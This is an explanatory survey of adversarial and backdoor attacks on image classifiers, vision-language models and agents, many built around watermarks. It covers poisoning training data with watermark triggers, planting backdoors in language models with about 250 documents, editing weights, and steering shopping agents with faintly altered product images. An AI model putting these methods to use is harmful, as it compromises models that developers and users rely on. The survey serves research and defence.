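Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a truck "bus". Call the photograph x and the attacker's change t. The attacker looks for the t that solves

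maximise bus(x + t) − truck(x + t)

subject to −ε ≤ tᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where "bus" and "truck" stand for the model's scores for those labels. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. With ε = 4, no pixel value moves by more than 4 of its 255 steps. This is the problem that watermark forgers solve, turned round: it fixes the size of the change and pushes the output as far as possible. An attack that aims at one chosen answer is targeted. If any wrong answer will do, the attack is untargeted, which is easier.

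A linear classifier shows why such a small change can be enough. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixel values, and the "bus" score minus the "truck" score is a weighted sum in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. "Truck" leads by 50. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 1 and lowers every value with a negative weight by 1, so that all the changes push the same way:

gain = ε × average size of a weight × number of values = 1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

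"Bus" now leads by 50. In a picture with only 100 values, the gain would have been 1. Random changes of the same size to 10,000 values mostly cancel out, shifting the difference by only about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument and called the effect "accidental steganography". The signs of the classifier's weights act as a watermark decoder's secret pattern, and the attacker's change acts as the watermark that matches it.

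A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the software that trains it can calculate how much the error would rise if a given pixel value rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error:

t = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the error on picture x with correct label y, ∇ₓ J is its gradient, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Later attacks usually take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each. People can still easily read handwritten digits altered with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

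The linear explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks respond linearly between a picture and its adversarial version, and found that they did not. The response was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Adding up small changes is therefore at best part of the reason deep networks are vulnerable, though the method derived from the linear explanation still works.

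### Using a watermark as the change

An attacker can also search only among the changes to an image that a watermark encoder can make. That leaves fewer options, so the change usually has to be larger. But people may mistake a visible mark for an ordinary logo, and the attacker doesn't need the model's gradients, because they can try different marks and check the model's outputs.

An arbitrary faint watermark is unlikely to fool the model. In the linear example, a watermark of strength 1 whose signs are unrelated to the weights is no better than random noise. It shifts the difference by about 1, but the attacker needs a shift of 50. The attacker has to make the mark stronger, try many marks, or use the model's weights to design one.

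In *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried many watermarks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. All 10,000 pictures in its test set served as both hosts and watermarks. For each host, a program picked 100 watermarks at random and embedded them in turn, each up to twice, until the classifier gave a wrong label. The program used the wavelet transform to add a faint copy of the watermark's coarse layer to the host's coarse layer and subtract it from the host's layers of detail.

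Over eight networks, the attack succeeded on an average of 95.47% of the host images and took 1.17 seconds per image. Among these networks, the success rate ranged from 89.77% on VGG19 to 98.71% on EfficientNetB0. On a Vision Transformer, the rate was only 66.66%. Xiang and colleagues also tried a version based on the DCT, but found no settings that made it efficient.

These rates are the share of hosts for which at least one watermark worked in up to 200 attempts. If each watermark independently had a 3% chance of working, that would be enough to reach 95%. The attack was also untargeted, and any wrong label counted, however low the classifier's confidence. Random-noise watermarks did nearly as well, at 88.82%, though the rates for the separate classes average about 90%. This suggests that a watermark's content matters less than its strength and the number of attempts.

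### Logos in the right place

A visible logo can change the picture far more than an invisible watermark can. Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, describe an attack that leaves the design of the logo alone and searches only for its position and transparency. Inside the logo's rectangle, each pixel value becomes

(α × logo + (255 − α) × original) / 255

where α, between 100 and 200, sets how opaque the logo is. The program looks for the position and the α that make the correct label least probable. It starts from several random placements, improves each with a mixture of jumps and small adjustments, and keeps the best. It needs the model's probabilities but not its weights.

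In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, university logos caused a wrong label in 97% of cases when the logo took up 4/9 of the picture, and in 69% when it took up 1/16. Covering nearly half of a picture could cause errors wherever the logo went, so the results for small logos are more informative. The smallest conference logos, which covered 2% to 3% of the picture, succeeded 60% of the time. The imitation iStockphoto mark, which nobody positioned to fool the model, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 62%. The marks and models differ, but the gap suggests that searching for a good position helps a lot.

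Jia and Cao also attacked a face recognition network with the logo placed only beside the face. For one university's logo, the success rate fell but was still between 54% and 62%.

Defences that clean up a picture before the model receives it did little against logos, because they remove fine detail and logos are coarser. After JPEG compression or either of two denoising methods, the logos still fooled the model 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 8% to 42% for two attacks that make small pixel changes.

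### Marks behind printed text

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into text, for example to read number plates or financial documents. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (Chen and Xu, 2020) proposes hiding the pixel changes that fool the model inside a watermark, such as the word "urgent" printed in grey behind the text. Most text has a plain white background, where scattered changes would look like dirt, but a watermark looks normal.

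*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) developed the idea into a targeted attack on Calamari-OCR, an open-source program, with full access to its weights. The attack places the mark over the target word and then adjusts only the pixels inside the mark. It produced the chosen text every time, whether it changed one letter or a whole word. In one example, it turned a favourable film review into a hostile one, with "funniest" read as "scariest" and "best" as "worst". The grey mark also reduced the further change needed by about 60% on average. When the mark was about ten pixels to the side of the letter, the success rate dropped below 50% for four of the five fonts.

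Chen and colleagues also tested the grey mark before any adjustment. It lowered accuracy from 100% to 76.8% for the font Georgia and to 6.6% for Courier, whose thin letters are easy to disturb. An ordinary watermark can therefore cause errors in this program, but making the program produce a particular wrong text takes computation. When Chen and colleagues ran the same computation with the correct text as the target, accuracy on the marked pictures returned to 100%.

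### One pattern for many pictures and models

The attacks so far search for a new mark, or a new position, for each picture. A company's watermark is more convenient, because the encoder can add much the same pattern to everything. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that attackers can have this convenience too. They looked for a single pattern v, with no entry larger than ξ, such that

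P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is the probability over natural pictures x, and δ is the share of pictures the attacker is willing to miss. Their program goes through a set of pictures one by one. If v does not yet change a picture's label, the program adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims v back to the limit. It repeats this until v works on enough of the set.

The patterns were learned from 10,000 pictures and could change each pixel value by at most 10 steps. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A pattern learned from only 500 pictures still changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet, although at least half of ImageNet's classes had no example among the 500.

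The patterns also transfer, meaning that one computed for one network often works on another. The table gives the share of labels changed.

| Pattern computed for | On CaffeNet | On GoogLeNet | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

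The linear example gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a second model's weights have the same sign as the first model's for 60% of the pixel values and the opposite sign for 40%. The attacker's pattern then keeps a fifth of its effect, a gain of 20 instead of 100. Random noise would gain about 1. A gain of 20 is too small to overturn a lead of 50, but it overturns any lead below 20. An attacker with no access to a model can therefore design a pattern on a similar one and expect some success.

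These rates count any change of label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the model mostly gave the altered pictures one of a few "dominant labels", which the program was not designed to target. As with learned shortcuts, one fixed mark can cause errors much more easily than it can cause a particular error.

### Ordinary watermarks and deepfake detectors

If a fixed pattern can mislead many models, a watermark that a company adds for honest reasons might do so by accident. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, tested this on nine detectors that label pictures of faces as real or fake. On unmarked pictures, the detectors recognised on average 84.49% of the real faces but only 43.07% of the fakes. With either of two learned watermarks added, MBRS or SepMark, recognition of fakes fell to about 38%, while recognition of real faces barely changed.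 Some detectors were affected much more than the average, including one based on EfficientNet, whose recognition of fakes fell from 53% to 28% with SepMark.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the detectors look for traces of forgery and label everything else as real, so a watermark that overlaps those traces makes a fake look genuine. However, the average loss from watermarks is small compared with the loss from ordinary handling such as JPEG compression, which alone cut recognition of fakes to 22%. The detectors were also poor to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a good detector would respond.

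Their remedy, AdvMark, is more relevant to attackers. It retrains a watermark encoder so that its mark pushes detectors towards the right answer, while the decoder can still read the payload. When SepMark was retrained this way using three detectors, the average share of fakes recognized by the other six rose from 44% to 70%. Swapping the labels during retraining should instead produce a working watermark that makes fakes pass as real.

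### Images that steer vision-language models and agents

A vision-language model answers in sentences, so an attacker can try to change what it says about a picture or make it repeat a chosen message. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that an attack through the image encoder, the part that processes the picture, changes the descriptions several open models give.

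Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tried to make the open model Qwen3-VL report one object in place of another, such as a cat instead of a dog. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one was. They achieved this for 38.2% of 469 pairs of pictures when they changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps, and for 72% when they allowed 16 steps. At 4 steps, the model confirmed the false object in 80.6% of cases, often alongside the real one. It tended to merge the two into one plausible scene, such as the false cat lying on the real dog's stone steps, so a person reading the answer would have little reason to be suspicious.

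Video was easier to attack. Changing pixel values by a single step replaced the object completely in 35.9% of clips. But Zhang and colleagues had full access to the model and did not require the changes to work on other models or survive compression. Changes this small would probably not survive the codecs used for online video. The clip also had to reach the model at the same frame rate as during the attack.

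Attacks are far less effective when one pattern must work on many pictures. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make four open models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers. Of 6,615 answers, the attack altered 66.4%, but only 0.756% contained any trace of the attacker's content, and 0.030% (two answers) contained the exact phrase. One model, BLIP-2, showed no effect. Liu and Lao argue that earlier work on universal attacks, which reported success rates of 60% to 80%, did not distinguish disrupting an answer from controlling it. They tested one combination of methods on seven photographs, so a better attack may exist, but the gap they measured matches the pattern in classifiers.

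Computer-using agents, which operate websites by reading screenshots, are an easier target because the attacker may only need to change which option the agent picks. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock online shop in which an agent had to pick one of five products. Agents based on four open models picked a product 83.7% of the time when its picture had been faintly altered, compared with 20.7% when it had not. Visibly printing "Choose this product" on the picture raised the rate to only 35.5%. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, the faint alteration raised the rate from 11.2% to 50.5%.

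The attack needs the weights of the target model or of the open model it was fine-tuned from. It carried over almost fully to three of four fine-tuned versions, and partly to the fourth. On two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, the altered product did hardly better than an unaltered one. Both models are small, so the strongest closed models might respond differently. JPEG compression and blurring weakened the attack substantially, but it regained much of its strength when Seip and Hein allowed for compression while computing the picture.

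The owner of a photograph can use the same weakness for protection. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that the effect on a model depended on the question. Models refused over 90% of privacy-invading questions about the pictures and still answered over 90% of legitimate ones.

### How these attacks differ from backdoors

Unlike a backdoor, a computed mark requires no tampering, only information about the finished model. The attack is much more reliable when the attacker has more information. Chen and colleagues had the full weights and got the text they wanted every time. Xiang and colleagues had up to 200 attempts per picture and usually got some wrong label. Seip and Hein had only similar models to practise on, and their attack almost never worked on the closed models. A planted trigger can produce a chosen answer on pictures the attacker has never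 seen, which none of the universal patterns did reliably.

A developer can get rid of a backdoor by training a new model on clean data, although Reese and colleagues report that removing one from an existing model without harming its normal performance remains unsolved. Replacing the model is a poor remedy for adversarial marks, because the old model was already clean and the new one will probably share some of its weaknesses. For example, a pattern computed for VGG-19 still changed 58% of ResNet-152's labels.

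The usual countermeasure is adversarial training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with digits, it cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. The protection tends to be narrow. Jia and Cao retrained a network on pictures with one university's logo, and attacks using that logo still succeeded half the time. Attacks using red text succeeded 91% of the time, though the average success rate for coloured text on the original network had been at most 76%.

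Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on a pool of ten universal patterns, but a new pattern computed against the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. Blocking known patterns would not help much either. When they ran their program five times on GoogLeNet, shuffling the pictures each time, it produced five nearly uncorrelated patterns, so a filter for one would miss the rest.

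## Planting a watermark trigger in a model during training

An attacker who can influence training picks a mark and a wrong answer, and the developer's own training procedure teaches the model to give that answer when the mark is present. In many published tests, models trained this way gave the chosen answer on more than 95% of new pictures with the mark. Some of these attacks used ordinary watermarking software.

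### How training builds the backdoor

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 50,000 pictures of vehicles, 5,000 of which show trucks. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker adds a mark to 500 of the truck pictures, changes their labels to "bus" and gets them into the training set. The poison rate is 1%.
2. The developer trains the model as usual. From the 49,500 clean pictures it learns to tell vehicles apart, and from the other 500 it learns to answer "bus" when the mark is present.
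3. The developer tests the model on pictures without the mark, and the accuracy looks normal.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the mark to a new picture of a truck, and the model labels it "bus".

Training minimises a single average that covers both tasks:

L(w) = (1/N) × [ Σ loss(f(x), y) + Σ loss(f(G(x)), "bus") ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, f for the model and N for the number of pictures, 50,000. The first sum runs over the clean pictures x with their correct labels y. The second runs over the attacker's 500 pictures, and G(x) is picture x with the mark added. The developer's program has only one list of pictures and labels, so it cannot separate the two sums.

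The altered pictures make up 1% of the set but soon account for most of the error. The usual loss for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label in the training set. Suppose the model has learned to recognise vehicles but not yet the mark. It gives the right label of each clean picture a probability of 0.99, which costs 0.01. Each altered picture still looks like a truck, so "bus" gets a probability of only 0.001, which costs 6.9. The totals are

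clean pictures: 49,500 × 0.01 ≈ 500

altered pictures: 500 × 6.9 ≈ 3,450

The altered pictures cause 87% of the remaining error, so reducing it mostly means matching the labels assigned to those pictures. Making the model less certain about trucks in general would help a little, but it would raise the error on the 4,500 clean trucks. The model could also memorise the 500 altered pictures one by one. Responding to the mark is simpler, because one feature accounts for all 500, and it doesn't raise the error on clean pictures because none of them contains the mark.

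This is also shortcut learning, but the model has to rely on the mark more heavily than when it learns one by accident. When a picture agency's mark appears on real buses, the model can recognise the bus itself, so it needs to give the mark only modest weight. The attacker's mark appears on trucks labelled "bus", so the model can fit those labels only if the mark outweighs the visible truck. That is probably why planted triggers work on almost any picture, while marks learned by accident mostly change the model's answer in doubtful cases.

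### What a trigger can do

The attacker decides what the trigger does by choosing the labels on the altered examples. Reese and colleagues describe the effects that the evaluators of IARPA's programme built into their test models. The table shows how an attacker could prepare examples for each effect.

| Effect | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Every marked picture gets the chosen label | Marked pictures of all classes, labelled "bus" |
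| Only trucks turn into buses | Marked trucks labelled "bus", and other marked vehicles with their correct labels |
| The mark works only in one place or one colour | Pictures with that version of the mark labelled "bus", and pictures with other versions labelled correctly |
| A colour change over the whole picture is the trigger | Pictures with a filter, such as a sepia tone, labelled "bus" |
| An object detector misses an object | Marked objects with their boxes deleted |
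| A detector misplaces a box or invents one | Marked pictures with a box moved or added |

The correctly labelled examples in the second and third rows prevent the model from learning that the mark always means "bus". The evaluators put up to four triggers in a single model, where a red shape could make the model give a class one wrong label and a blue shape could make it give another. They could have added more triggers, but at the risk of more accidental errors.

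In object detection, a trigger can affect a single object. In one test picture of several zebras, a patch on one zebra made the detector miss it but still find the others. Other triggers, in the background, affected every object of a class. One picture had its trigger on a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

The whole-picture colour change is the closest of these to an invisible watermark, because neither is confined to one part of the picture. Many methods for finding triggers assume the trigger is a compact patch, and Reese and colleagues chose colour filters partly to challenge that assumption.

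Models that control machines can learn triggers too. In one simulation, researchers trained a small vehicle with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, to drive to a target. They reversed the reward whenever other moving objects flanked or tailed the vehicle, so it learned to pursue an obstacle in those situations. It behaved normally when the same objects moved at random. The trigger was a pattern of movement, so the experiment does not show that a watermark would activate a backdoor in a control model.

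The same attack should in principle work on a vision-language model. Its training examples pair a picture with text instead of a label, so the attacker would pair watermarked pictures with a chosen sentence.

### Patches and blended pictures

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered the case of a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and checks only its accuracy. Their first experiment used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a model mistake one digit for another. The models gave the chosen wrong answer on at least 99.91% of the marked digits, and their error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

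They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a picture about the size of a Post-it note. A yellow square worked on 90.3% of stop signs, a bomb on 94.2% and a flower on 93.7%. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. With the bomb as the trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who had a model without the backdoor for comparison might have noticed this drop by checking each class separately.

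Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons near the end of the sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons remained when a user kept the earlier layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When the attacker first made the connections to those neurons in the original model twenty times stronger, the retrained model's accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. Because the Swedish signs had different classes, the trigger now caused errors in general instead of one chosen answer.

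The company in this scenario controls the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, such as one dishonest member of a data-collection team, who can add a few pictures but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. They attacked face recognition, where the aim is to pass as someone with access to a building. Instead of pasting a patch, they could blend a whole trigger picture t into each photograph:

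G(x) = (1 − λ)x + λt

A small λ makes the trigger faint. About 50 altered pictures in a training set of around 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. Five were enough for a narrower backdoor that responds only to pictures very similar to one image.

### Watermarks as triggers

A blended picture is still visible on close inspection, especially against a dark background, so anyone who reviews the training data could notice it. Watermark designers had already solved this problem, and one early attack, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), used techniques for hiding messages to make scattered triggers that people overlook.

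In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a learned watermark encoder for an attack known as ISSBA. They trained an encoder and decoder using StegaStamp's design, then used the encoder to hide the same short string, such as the name of the target label, in every picture they altered. The encoder fits the mark to each picture, so the pixels it changes differ between pictures even though the string stays the same.

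A classifier can learn a watermark trigger even though the mark looks different in every picture. The watermark's decoder is itself a neural network that recovers the string from any marked picture, so the marks must share features that a network can detect. Training rewards the classifier for detecting them.

With a poison rate of 10%, ISSBA succeeded on 99.5% of pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and on all pictures in a test with the faces of 100 celebrities. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both tests. At a poison rate of 2%, the success rate was still above 95%. An encoder trained on either dataset worked almost as well for attacking the model trained on the other, so an attacker can reuse an existing encoder. The trigger also worked on pictures of random noise.

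Li and colleagues also tested whether each mark was specific to its picture by adding the mark made for one picture to another. The success rate dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on faces, probably because faces resemble one another and so do their marks. Whether the marks are specific matters to defenders because many detection methods are based on the assumption that a single pattern triggers the backdoor in every picture.

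The "invisible" marks change some pixel values considerably. On average, the most altered value in an ImageNet picture changed by 83 on a 255-step scale, compared with 23 for a blended trigger. Li and colleagues argue that their pictures still look more natural, which is plausible because the encoder can hide large changes in textured areas. However, they relied on their own impression instead of asking independent viewers.

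*Spy-Watermark* (2024) describes an attack in which an encoder mixes a watermark into an internal description of a picture and then rebuilds the picture. The encoder learns to make watermarks that survive damage because, during its training, a program masks, rotates or rescales the rebuilt picture, or adds noise to it, and a second network has to recover the watermark. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on every marked picture in three collections: CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs, and ten classes from ImageNet. The table compares it with three other attacks on CIFAR-10.

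| Trigger | No damage | Rotation | Noise | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 96.2% | 33.9% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 49.3% | 99.9% | 66.5% |
| ISSBA | 98.6% | 60.2% | 98.8% | 67.5% |
| *Spy-Watermark* | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

The test favoured the new attack because its encoder had been trained on the same kinds of damage. The comparison also depends on how well the older attacks were set up. ISSBA reached only 68% on the ten ImageNet classes here, while its designers reported 99.5% on 200 classes.

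Masking part of the picture reduced *Spy-Watermark*'s success rate on CIFAR-10 to 34.1%, while ISSBA's was 99.0%. But the ISSBA model correctly classified only 10.1% of masked pictures without the trigger, about the same as guessing among ten classes. It was probably giving almost every masked picture the target label, so the 99.0% is not evidence that the trigger survived.

Attackers can hide a mark in many other places. Chen and Xu (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition*, split a picture into layers ranked by how much each contributes to it, and replaced the least important layers with those of a trigger picture. *Bloodroot* (2025) used existing audio watermarking models to add a trigger to about 1% of the training recordings.

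### Leaving the labels alone

All the attacks so far give pictures the wrong label, which a careful reviewer could notice even if the mark itself is invisible. Clean-label attacks avoid this by marking only correctly labeled pictures of buses, but they are harder to carry out. A marked bus still looks like a bus, so the model already gives it the right label with a probability of 0.99. The loss on that picture is only 0.01, and learning the mark would barely reduce it.

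In *Invisible Poison*, Ning, Li and colleagues overcame this with a trigger that strongly disturbs the model's internal features, the numbers it computes from a picture before choosing a label. They trained a network to turn an ordinary trigger picture into something that looks like noise to people but produces about three times the response in the early layers of a classifier. They then mixed this noise half and half with pictures of the target class. The mixed pictures have very different features from other pictures of that class, so the model has to learn separately that they belong to it. Afterwards, a picture of anything else with the same noise has similar features to the mixed pictures and gets the same label.

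The team tested the attack on ten ImageNet classes with 500 training pictures each, and repeated it with ten randomly chosen target classes. In digital tests, where the trigger reached the model without any loss of quality, the results were:

| Altered pictures | Share of the training set | Success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 94.3% | 0.1 points |
| 50 | 1% | 97.2% | 0.1 points |
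| 250 | 5% | 99.7% | 0.3 points |
| 500 | 10% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

The attacker did not need to know anything about the victim's model. In a second test, 20 altered pictures let 97.8% of the marked advertisements get past a program that recognises advertisements.

The low poison rates are a little misleading, because 50 pictures are 1% of the whole set but 10% of the target class, and 500 are the entire class. The attack's name is probably an exaggeration too. Mixing a photograph half and half with noise halves the photograph's own contrast, so someone who could compare it with the original would probably notice a difference, although Ning and colleagues describe the two as almost identical.

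### A watermark that takes over an image editor

A backdoor can make a generative model produce a picture the attacker has chosen, whereas a classifier can only output a label from a fixed list. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, planted a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "change the church to a mosque". They wanted the model to follow the instruction unless the photograph contained the watermark, in which case it should produce one fixed picture whatever the instruction was.

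They continued the model's training on 10,000 pairs of original and edited pictures, with a poison rate of 10%. Each altered example combined a watermarked photograph, an ordinary instruction and the attacker's fixed picture as the desired result. For every example, the loss had two parts:

loss = ‖ε − ε′‖² + MSE(y, ỹ)

The first part of the loss is the usual one for a diffusion model. The training program adds random noise ε to the desired picture y, the model estimates that noise as ε′, and this part measures the error in the estimate. The second part is the average squared difference between y and ỹ, the picture left after removing the estimated noise. For clean photographs, y is the properly edited picture, and for marked ones it is the picture the attacker chose.

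The team compared three existing watermark encoders, each embedding the same 100-bit message in every marked picture. They tested the attack on 1,000 further pictures and counted it as successful if the output was close enough to the attacker's picture.

| Watermark | Success on marked pictures | Unmarked pictures that set off the backdoor | Similarity of edited picture to original |
|---|---|---|---|
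| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.759 |
| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 0.745 |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 0.685 |

The last column applies to ordinary editing of unmarked pictures, where the untouched model scored 0.822. The models trained with StegaStamp and RoSteALS triggers matched the untouched model on a measure of how well edits followed the instruction. The backdoor therefore left the editor usable but made it change more of the picture than before.

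How much each watermark changes the pixels does not explain the ranking. According to the study's quality measurements, VINE, the least visible of the three, typically changes a pixel value by about 3 steps, StegaStamp by 6 or 7 and RoSteALS by about 10, yet StegaStamp worked best.

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation. InstructPix2Pix compresses each photograph into a compact representation and works on that. They suggest that a watermark helps the attacker only if it changes this representation, and StegaStamp changed it the most. The explanation makes sense, because the model cannot respond to anything the compression removes. But the team presents it as an assumption, and three watermarks are too few to establish it. Varying the strength of a single watermark would be a better test.

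They also damaged the photographs before giving them to the model. VINE had done too poorly to include.

| Damage | StegaStamp success | RoSteALS success |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the picture erased | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Brightness change | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Contrast change | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
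| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Rotation and cropping also weaken StegaStamp as an ordinary watermark. The result for blur is more informative because StegaStamp's training includes blur. A watermark that StegaStamp's decoder can still read may no longer activate a backdoor, because the editing model learned to detect the mark separately, from undamaged pictures. An attacker could probably improve these figures by including damaged copies of the watermarked pictures among the altered training examples.

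JPEG compression also caused 8.3% of pictures without a watermark to set off the StegaStamp backdoor, compared with none before compression. Most photographs online are JPEGs, so users of a backdoored editor might soon notice that it sometimes returns the same unrelated picture.

The attack also needs more access than data poisoning usually does. A developer who trains the model in the standard way uses only the first part of the loss. With that part alone, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time with StegaStamp and 34.2% with RoSteALS, and unmarked pictures set off the backdoor 11.2% and 30.1% of the time, respectively. To reach a 95.6% success rate, the attacker must also control how the model is trained, or release the finished model under their own name.

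An attacker with that control can plant several triggers at once. When the team linked different hidden messages to different output pictures, the success rate stayed stable as the number of message-picture pairs grew. A simple trigger does not need a payload, but here the payload lets the attacker choose among several outputs.

Chen and colleagues also suggest a benign use. If an editing service trained its model this way, owners could watermark their photographs so that the model would refuse to edit them.

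### How much poison a large model needs

Poisoning 1% of a dataset of a billion pictures takes ten million poisoned pictures. If attackers always needed to poison a fixed share of the data, large models would be safe from most of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attacks on language models instead need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even as the dataset grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

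Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained on 250 such documents, but not when trained on 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. When the team attacked models during fine-tuning, the number of altered examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

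The loss calculation suggests that this happens because each altered example pushes the model towards the backdoor. Clean examples barely counteract that push because they do not contain the trigger. Adding clean data therefore dilutes the attack much less than the percentages imply, though it may still have some effect. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone in a related experiment, a backdoor that had worked almost every time slowly weakened.

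No experiment on this scale settles the question for pictures, but smaller ones suggest the same answer. About 50 altered pictures were enough for a success rate above 90% both in the face-recognition test with 600,000 pictures and in *Invisible Poison*'s test with 5,000. The two attacks used different triggers and models, so the match may be a coincidence. A subtle watermark could also need more examples than a rare phrase. ISSBA still worked on ImageNet at a 2% poison rate, which amounts to 2,000 pictures.

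### Changing the model instead of the data

An attacker who can alter the model's files can plant a trigger without poisoning the training data. In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used seven lines of code to add a single neuron after the first layer of a trained network. The neuron stays inactive until the first layer's output contains a certain pattern, and then it changes the model's answer. Many faint watermarks produce that pattern, so the attacker can use a new one for every picture.

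The attack succeeded every time on eight models and five image datasets, and did not reduce the models' accuracy on clean images. It survives ordinary fine-tuning because developers usually leave the first layer unchanged. When the attacker embeds the watermark in repeated small steps, the attack also survives JPEG compression.

Extra code is easier to find than a pattern spread over millions of weights. Reese and colleagues left attacks that add code out of their programme partly for this reason, arguing that a buyer can check a model's structure against the published design and ask about any difference. Liu and colleagues doubt that many people make this check. Of the 400 researchers, practitioners and students they surveyed, 94.5% had used models from the internet or other outside suppliers. Only 21.8% of the practitioners said that they inspect the code of such models by hand, and 27.6%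 said that they adopt them without any check. Even among security researchers, only 54.8% said that they inspect the code. The survey is more worrying for ordinary companies than for military or intelligence buyers, who could make the check compulsory.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a more elaborate version that uses cryptography, placing a small program beside an image classifier. The attacker hides a message and a digital signature in the last bits of certain pixels. If the signature is valid, the program replaces the classifier's answer, and otherwise it does nothing. Only someone with the secret key can make a working trigger, and nobody can discover the backdoor just by submitting pictures. But the program is visible to anyone who reads the code, and JPEG compression would destroy a message stored in the last bits.

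Attackers can edit a model's weights directly instead of poisoning data or adding code. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that does this to language models. It needs only 15 clean examples and altered versions of them, and its success rate is often close to 100%. The attacker can then upload the edited model to a public site under a name similar to the original's.

### Using a backdoor to prove ownership

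The owner of a model can use the same mechanism to recognise stolen copies. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract pictures and gave each a random label, such as "automobile" for a pattern of coloured shapes. They trained a classifier on these pictures along with its normal data. An independently trained model is unlikely to match the random labels, so a model that does is almost certainly a copy.

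| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Agreement on the 100 secret pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without the secret pictures | 93.4% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, with the secret pictures | 93.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, without the secret pictures | 74.0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, with the secret pictures | 73.7% | 100% |

If an unrelated model had a one-in-ten chance of matching the label on each picture, the probability that it would match at least 50 of the 100 would be below one in 10²². The owner can run this test by submitting the pictures to a rival's online service, without access to the rival's files.

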